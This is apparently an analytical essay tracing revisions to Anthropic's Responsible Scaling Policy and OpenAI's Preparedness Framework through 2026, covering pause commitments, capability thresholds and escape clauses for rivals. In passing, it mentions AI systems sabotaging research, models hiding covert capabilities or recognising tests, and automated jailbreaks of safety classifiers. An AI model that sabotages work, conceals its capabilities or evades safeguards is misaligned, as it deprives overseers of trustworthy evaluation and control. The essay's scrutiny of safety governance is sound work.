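The first version's escape clause covered only a "situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause "imminent global catastrophe" unless stopped, when AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

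In version 2.0, Anthropic moved the clause to a footnote and made it much easier to satisfy. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did lower them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

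Anthropic reasoned that in such a world its own models would add little to the danger. It had rejected similar reasoning in a 2023 footnote about how to measure a model's risk, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Anthropic did not list the new clause among the notable changes in version 2.0's changelog.

The later clause's one advantage is that Anthropic would have to admit its own systems were contributing to the risk. This resembles the penalty in METR's proposal, although METR wanted the developer to say outright that its work was unsafe. The first clause required no such admission, but its condition was so extreme that Anthropic could hardly have invoked it in response to an ordinary competitor.

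Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the broader clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They add that many people still took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic probably encouraged that reading by emphasising the pause in its response to the British government. Version 2.0 stayed in force until March 2025, and the next two versions kept the clause unchanged.

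### Withdrawing the promise to define ASL-4

In version 2.0, Anthropic was still promising to define capability thresholds for ASL-4 and, before releasing any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, to check whether it crossed them. It published two thresholds beyond ASL-3 in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. A model would cross the first if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, fitting two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

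Anthropic expected these thresholds to require ASL-4 safeguards or stronger, but it gave few details. In the same revision, it dropped its promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance. It explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It would also describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

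The change attracted attention in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that revisions went through a rigorous process and needed the board's approval. After publication, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the policy still lacked the warning tests Anthropic had promised in 2023.

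Both sides were partly right. Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May, because it had removed the promise in March. But critics objected to the timing, since the promise would have fallen due less than two months later. One reader of Lovely's article wondered whether the old promise would have applied at all, since Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. That defence looks weak, because under the 2023 text, triggering the warning tests was enough for the promise to apply.

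Lovely's word "quietly" fairly describes the public log, where Anthropic's March entry mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning that the old commitment had been dropped. However, in the policy's own changelog, reproduced in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company stated plainly that it had decided not to keep the earlier commitment.

### An amendment a week before release

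On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic published version 2.2. Its only listed change was to the ASL-3 security standard, which covers protection of the model weights against theft. Anthropic had previously promised to guard against most insiders, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

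Despite its name, the "sophisticated insider" category depends on access, not skill. It includes anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised strong controls on other staff, but those staff have the least opportunity to steal a model.

Anthropic argued that neither of the relevant threats called for more protection against theft of the model's weights. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, it said, so insider theft added little to the overall risk. For automated AI research, it considered sabotage by the AI system itself the main danger. The argument about weapons has a gap, though, since a single employee who stole the weights could publish them and give everyone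 an unguarded model.

Anthropic described the amendment in its log as "a minor revision". A commenter on Lovely's article said Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements", and Lovely agreed that this was a more significant retreat than the one he had written about. The published explanation is consistent with Anthropic either correcting a standard that never suited the threat or lowering one it couldn't meet in time.

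A notice period would have made the motive matter less. Anthropic's rules required it to publish a change before the change took effect, but didn't specify how long before. If the rules had required ninety days' notice, as the invented company's firm promise does, the old wording would still have applied when Opus 4 came out.

### Acting without knowing whether the threshold was crossed

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the release of Opus 4 the policy's "first real test". Anthropic had expected in 2023 that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and they did after twenty months.

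The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or use weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so the company began preparing the safeguards for its next top model. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had examined. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 but couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards while it continued to investigate.

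In its announcement, Anthropic described applying the safeguards to Opus 4 as a proactive decision, which the policy allowed. Anthropic did choose to prepare early, but the rule-out standard required the safeguards once the company could not show that the model was well below the threshold. OpenAI has also made precautionary classifications of this kind.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. For security, Anthropic used more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, the limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

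Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the safeguards against misuse that they were weaker when an attacker needed only a little guidance or chose a route to a weapon that the company had not focused on. It considered such threats less likely and did not interpret its standard as requiring strong assurance against them. So even when a company promises a specific result, it may still decide what counts as achieving it.

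Anthropic later said the policy had forced it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and to develop better classifiers. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy. But the order of events supports the account. Anthropic specified the standard, published its plans, built the safeguards, and then used them when the policy required it.

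Anthropic had less success in settling whether the threshold had been crossed. By February 2026, its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was either low or high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said the uncertainty had weakened the public case for other companies and governments to act.

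### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

The same difficulty arose with Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then need ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

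Version 2.2 let Anthropic conclude that a model was below the threshold if it could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If the model could perform them, Anthropic had to consider the much vaguer question of whether it could replace a junior researcher.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". For this reason, it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the February announcement.

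Anthropic had left open whether Opus 4 reached the threshold and applied the full safeguards, whereas it judged that Opus 4.6 fell short and supplied a sabotage report in place of the written case. Under the rule-out standard, a subjective judgement that a model falls short is acceptable only if the evidence behind it is strong, and Anthropic had just said that such evidence was getting harder to obtain. The sabotage report reduced the practical difference because it included much of what the written case would have contained.

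Williams and Freund report Anthropic's later argument that demanding requirements had given it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. That incentive was probably weak here because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, so the main extra requirement was a document similar to one it was already writing. The incentive would have been much stronger at the next research threshold, which required protection against theft by states. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with a single one in version 3, which also dropped the pause commitment, so neither was tested further.

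## Anthropic in 2026: the withdrawal of the pause commitment

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence and the pause commitment it summarised. Anthropic now states separately what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

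### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Most of what Anthropic removed concerned models more capable than its current ones. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy set out safeguards for two levels ahead and the new one for only the next level. Anthropic no longer promises security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models, or a written case for the safety of a model that can do a junior researcher's job. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy, without giving a reason.

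Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards when it withdrew the pause commitment, and it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with better ones. An officer is still responsible for the policy, and staff can still report violations anonymously. Once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures.

The new policy centres on a table of four capability thresholds, which lists Anthropic's plans beside its recommendations for the industry. One threshold concerns models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses of such a model and to advise governments on detecting the threat. The rule-out standard is now mostly a recommendation to the industry, and it is much more demanding than Anthropic's own plan. Anthropic recommends that a developer make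 a strong argument that the model would not make even a well-funded group significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require protecting the model from theft by states.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals with dates, and Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead with them.

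### The promises to delay that remain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the appendix contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

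Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay such a model. Under the first, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

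These promises do not cover the situation Anthropic says it fears, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also require clear or strong evidence about rivals before Anthropic has to wait, which the appendix concedes it will often lack. The old policy treated uncertainty about a model as a reason to restrict it, but uncertainty about competitors now counts in favour of going ahead.

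The biological weapons threshold that led to the ASL-3 safeguards no longer comes with an explicit promise to delay. Williams and Freund note it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, published a defence of it the day it came out. He wrote that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and that he had described them in a private document, which he might adapt for publication. He did not want Anthropic to commit to pausing in those circumstances because he doubted that anyone could define them reliably. This is a case of withholding, although the document is his own and may not be company policy.

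### The case for the change

Anthropic's argument starts with its tests, which by early 2026 could not show whether its models were safe or dangerous. Karnofsky thought this undermined the original plan. He and METR had imagined a recognisable threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. A company that paused on ambiguous evidence would stop its own work without convincing anyone else to stop.

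The required safeguards were also becoming much harder to build. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next weapons and research thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

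Anthropic quotes a report by the research institute RAND to show how hard the problem is. The report describes the highest of RAND's five security levels as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, however, equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's level 4. That level may also have been out of reach for one company on Anthropic's timetable, but RAND's remark about level 5 doesn't establish that.

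Anthropic argued that pausing would achieve little if its rivals carried on. It said that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that a company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky added that some companies not far behind would welcome a pause as a chance to overtake. He expected that a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded in the current political climate. He also thought that a proposal for everyone to stop would be more credible from a company in the lead than from one that had fallen behind.

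One reader objected that a company can stop being cautious, and that a careful developer may no longer deserve to be called careful if it keeps pace with a reckless one. This weakens the argument that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, since the safety benefit depends on Anthropic continuing to behave differently from reckless developers once it gets there.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that the old policy distorted its judgement of risk. Karnofsky said that the requirements people read into it were harming risk assessment and planning. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the next thresholds would have severe consequences, so they would have had to keep arguing either that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were adequate. He said he would not have been excited to work on Risk Reports under those conditions.

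Karnofsky's account is valuable because outsiders can rarely see such pressure and because it is unflattering to his employer. It also fits the earlier worked example, in which a heavier penalty gave the developer more reason to decide that a threshold had not been crossed. But he had been pushing for the new policy for a year and was defending it when he gave the account. He also has a family financial interest in Anthropic, as one commenter pointed out.

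Of these arguments, only the one about rivals directly supports removing the pause. If tests are ambiguous, a company can look for a clearer trigger, and if its staff are under pressure to interpret results conveniently, it can give the decision to someone else. The argument about rivals was also a prediction, since Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

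### What people had been told

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When he questioned them about what he saw as a broken promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities, he says, they replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more. He says none of them told him that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones.

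Karnofsky had already conceded part of this. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He wished the original policy had not given it so strongly. He also maintained that his own writing had always presented the policies mainly as a route to regulation, and had discussed escape clauses. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been clear and complained instead about what other employees had said.

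Critics also cited a remark by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the text as it then stood, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it. He added that he had always said the policies would work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that the text had never included the most important condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders still had to think pausing was a good idea, since otherwise they would change the policy. In his view, an honest version would have told readers that Anthropic was publishing an internal document for transparency and promising nothing about its future.

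Another critic said the revision broke a meaningful promise that many people had relied on, including in career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. He had mostly seen people cite Hubinger's remark, which Hubinger said they had mischaracterised.

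Habryka reports what the employees told him and what prompted the conversations, but he doesn't name them, so his account is a partial answer. The evidence about careers is thinner because the critic who raised the subject referred to people in general, not to a particular person or job. The best specific evidence is Anthropic's own description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That description doesn't depend on memories of private conversations.

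Karnofsky rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, saying that he had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025 and that it had taken a year of hard work. This shows that there was resistance inside the company, but outsiders could not see it or count on it. The timing also supports the critics, because when Anthropic issued version 2.2 in May 2025, with the public commitment still in its opening lines, Karnofsky, who would lead the rewrite, had already been arguing for a new policy for three months. Someone who joined Anthropic that summer because of the commitment could not have learned this from the published text.

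### Does the escape clause answer the charge?

Anthropic can fairly say that it never promised to pause regardless of what other developers did, because its commitment had included an escape clause for careless rivals since October 2024. The clause was in a footnote, and readers who believed otherwise had either missed it or listened to employees who didn't mention it.

But Anthropic did not use the clause. By its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen when it removed the pause commitment, and an exception for emergencies does not justify cancelling the rule before an emergency occurs. Anthropic removed the commitment under its general power to amend the policy, so the defence has to rest on that power and on its repeated statements that the policy was a living document.

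Critics had expected the policy, as a living document, to change mainly in its details. Karnofsky said he would never have agreed in 2023 to limit changes in that way, and that he expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. Both expectations were reasonable, and the policy's text was consistent with either. It described how Anthropic would approve a change but did not mark any commitment as harder to remove than the rest.

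The charge of a broken promise is wrong if it means that Anthropic disobeyed the policy in force, since there was no known case in which the old text required a pause and Anthropic carried on. The charge is much stronger if it means that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on a commitment and withdrew it before keeping it required any sacrifice. This resembles the problem Kydland and Prescott described, although they expected the temptation to come when the promise fell due, whereas Anthropic acted earlier, when it could see that the commitment would become difficult to keep.

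Karnofsky had considered keeping the old text until Anthropic needed to invoke the clause, and he said this would not obviously have been the wrong decision. One of his reasons against it was that teams needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. Waiting would have helped outsiders, though, because Anthropic would have had to say publicly that a rival had triggered the clause, and perhaps which one, and to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own.

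Part of that obligation remains in the Risk Reports. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

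### Why GovAI's authors preferred open revision

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. In their analysis, Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the commitment and actually pause. It would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came. That would give it a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot.
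- It could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures.

Some critics preferred open revision because it was more honest about constraints than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause, so they saw the revision as a smaller loss than other critics did. They also valued the new documents, particularly their coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them.

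The objection to the escape clause also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the danger, and it still has an incentive to exaggerate that argument, although approval by the board and the Trust may restrain the company.

The list also leaves out intermediate options. Anthropic could have announced the revision months before it took effect, or kept an unconditional pause for a few extreme cases. Williams and Freund suggest others, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve every release above a certain capability. Such promises would be a small burden on Anthropic even if no rival copied them, so the argument about competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

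They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and did not expect a report admitting unacceptable risk to have the same effect. They worried that other companies might cite Anthropic when weakening their own frameworks, without publishing similar reports. And they argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

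Some readers were much harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. This slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic also promised to maintain ASL-3 protections, but it fairly describes how the company would judge most releases. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

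### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic amended version 3 four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover and would "strongly consider" doing so. Mathur reported in late November, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that the company had since chosen to put off training a model by at least six weeks. The sentence added in April means readers know a pause is possible, but it gives them no grounds for complaint if Anthropic doesn't pause.

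Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened the policy because someone other than Anthropic's managers can now start a review. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and refined its rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

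The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to write. Version 3.0 kept the old test of whether a model could fit two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which may have a smaller effect on progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. Anthropic said in its public log that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, though in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

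Version 3.4, on 8 July, narrowed the definition again. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems normally improve ninefold a year, counting both computing power and better methods. A chip shortage would cut that to threefold, but AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. Each year now brings as much progress as two years would have without them (three times three), so they have doubled the rate. Version 3.4 does not count this as dramatic acceleration, because the observed rate is no faster than before the shortage, and progress would have to reach about 81-fold a year to qualify.

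Anthropic says it changed the definition because it wants to identify the start of runaway improvement, and a steady overall rate may simply continue. The new definition also depends more on something outsiders can partly observe. However, AI systems could take over much of the research without crossing this part of the threshold. A model would still cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The wording matters because the two remaining promises to delay and the main requirement for outside review depend on this threshold.

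Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read one. Anthropic now promises to show it to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. In the same revision, it promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version.

### What happened to the Roadmap's goals

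Karnofsky based the Roadmap on what he had learned from the ASL-3 safeguards. Protecting models against jailbreaks had required work from many departments, including the engineers who ran the production systems and the staff who handled customers' complaints about false alarms. People with other priorities cooperated because the policy had made this a company goal. The security standard worked less well because staff disagreed about whether it meant something achievable but unambitious or something too ambitious to be reasonably achievable. He concluded that a difficult but achievable target is the best way to push a company to act.

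Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of those it has completed or changed. By 19 October 2026, it had reported these outcomes:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two; logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
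| List the components of an extremely secure research environment and estimate costs | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" after one postponement |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by its Advanced AI Framework; logged on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that links a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
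| Outperform outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with entrants to its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past the safeguards. It tested eight questions on each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself, but it had published the test eight months earlier, so readers would have noticed if it had switched to an easier one.

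Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the secure research environment to spend the resources on broader security improvements. It also said it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported that it had built prototypes and listed the necessary controls but had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original plan. Flexible goals are meant to allow postponement for more urgent safety work, and because Anthropic had published a date, it at least had to explain the delay.

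The goal about Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, came closest to failing outright. Anthropic kept the document public and measured its models against it. It also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely after the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to stop, but Anthropic also retired the goal eighteen days after its target date and did not replace it with another dated alignment goal.

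The timing is awkward because the Roadmap says AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it still lists consistent alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by then.

Some goals are also worded so that Anthropic can hardly miss them. After the data report, it promised to set a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one, and it chose the announcement. It has also promised that by 15 January 2027 it will publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. If it publishes no proposal, outsiders can only hold it to giving an explanation.

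### What the Risk Reports add

Anthropic published the first Risk Report in February 2026 alongside version 3.0. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways in which the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Outsiders can dispute these claims one at a time, which is harder with a bare statement that a model has not crossed a threshold.

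Outsiders still depend heavily on what Anthropic chooses to show them. METR questioned the methodology of one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but its policy requires a review only if the Trust requests one, or if Anthropic publishes a significantly redacted report on a model that it has itself judged to be over the automated research threshold. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive to declare the threshold uncrossed, though a much weaker one than when crossing it might have led to a pause.

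By November 2026, Anthropic may have begun applying some of these provisions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market flotation. This is weak evidence on its own. If the activated part is the automated research threshold, Anthropic will have to submit any significantly redacted report on the model to outside reviewers.

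## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework still contains the kind of rule that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. If a model reaches the framework's highest capability level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later.

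### High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, almost certainly applied to Astra. The definition OpenAI applied to Astra matches the one in this version nearly word for word. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, also found that OpenAI's safety page featured this version until an update detected on 19 August 2026. However, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) describes a 29-page document, while the April 2025 file has 21 pages, so OpenAI may have issued a later edition.

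The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
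| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

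A model rated High in any of the three areas needs strong protection against theft. If the rating is in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Only a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale inside the company.

The framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, even one OpenAI never plans to release. It gives many examples of safeguards suitable for High but none for Critical. Instead, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This was only a forecast, but it gave readers reason to think they would see the missing standard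 before OpenAI needed it.

OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by running automated tests with warning marks set in advance, adding expert investigations where it wants more evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

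OpenAI did not adopt the rule-out standard in this text. If a model stays below the warning marks, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, and it judges doubtful cases on all the evidence. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold.

When the framework came out, ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". ailabwatch objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, which made the framework "not much of a commitment" in effect. It also pointed out that OpenAI had yet to work out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI explains in the framework that it will tailor safeguards to each risk and that many of the techniques need more research. That is a fair reason to leave the methods open,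 but OpenAI could still have said how often a safeguard may fail.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It already tied limits on release and development to levels of risk, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* notes. It had four risk levels, and OpenAI later dropped the lower two, Low and Medium, because it had not been using them to make decisions.

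OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. Previously, it reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. A model that refuses dangerous questions does badly on these tests, even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. Under version 2, staff list the ways harm could occur, match each one with a safeguard, and assess how well that safeguard works.

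OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. It also removed persuasion from the framework, the change that Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, put in their headline. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and that it would rely on its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2023 text had defined Critical persuasion in roughly those terms. thezvi also regretted the removal of the lower levels, because they had given readers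 a scale for comparing models that were not yet dangerous.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI's head of preparedness had left the role weeks before version 2 of the framework came out, without a company announcement. A spokesperson replied that the former head had been closely involved in writing the new version and that OpenAI had moved all governance to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, which limits their independence from the people they advise.

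### The clause about rivals

Version 2 includes an escape clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a system would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It may then lower its requirements in the area concerned, provided that it:

- has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this
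- judges that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show that they are

These conditions are stricter in one respect than Anthropic's clause at the time, which also covered rivals that were close to crossing a threshold. But they don't require OpenAI to say that its own work has become unsafe, which METR's 2023 proposal would have required.

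OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it ensures that OpenAI's safeguards would not be the weakest. But the condition sets no minimum, so if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy it with very few.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the escape clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate in an ordinary review, and the framework would not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI did not mention the clause in any of its three announcements about Astra in August and September 2026.

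### High as a precaution

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The framework required the High safeguards only if OpenAI decided that the model had crossed the threshold, so OpenAI went beyond the framework by applying them early. In June, it had publicly described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the threshold.

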